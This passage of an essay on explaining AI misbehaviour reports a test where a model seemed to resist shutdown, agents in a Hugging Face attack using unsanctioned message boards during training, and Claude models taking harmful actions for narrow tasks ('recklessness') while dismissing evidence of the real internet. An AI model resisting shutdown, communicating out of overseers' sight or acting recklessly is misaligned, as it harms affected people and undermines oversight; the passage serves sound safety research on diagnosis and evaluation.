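Reproducing a behaviour without asking why it occurs can lead to the wrong diagnosis. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* discusses a test in which a model seemed to resist being shut down. The model had been told to finish a set of mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown, but it was unclear which instruction took priority. The behaviour disappeared once researchers added a sentence telling the model to put the shutdown instruction first. Repeating the original test a thousand times would have reproduced the apparent resistance without showing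 that the unclear priority might explain it. Clarifying the instruction may not settle the cause in every such case, since it can also make a model comply for reasons unrelated to the confusion.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack could not show how the agents had learned to behave as they did, however completely it reconstructed their actions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part, explains that the agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, but this was outside the investigation's scope.

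Anthropic investigated security incidents involving its own Claude models and identified two recurring problems. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, which Anthropic calls recklessness. These descriptions connect several incidents and may help people anticipate others. They are closer to an explanation than a transcript is, but "recklessness" still only describes a pattern in the model's behaviour. Finding out which part of training produced it would take experiments such as METR's ablations.

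The model may also change while people are studying it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because the problems arose much earlier in development. An explanation that is right for an early checkpoint can also be wrong for a later one. At step 1,400, memorisation was a good explanation of the addition network's correct answers. By step 14,000, that explanation was false, although the network gave the same answers to the training pairs.

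A developer who updates a model every week would therefore have to recheck an explanation after each update. This is easier if the explanation makes predictions that are easy to test. For the addition network, an engineer could remove the five frequencies from each new checkpoint and see whether its accuracy still collapses. If it doesn't, the network now adds in some other way, even if the unmodified checkpoint still gets every answer right.
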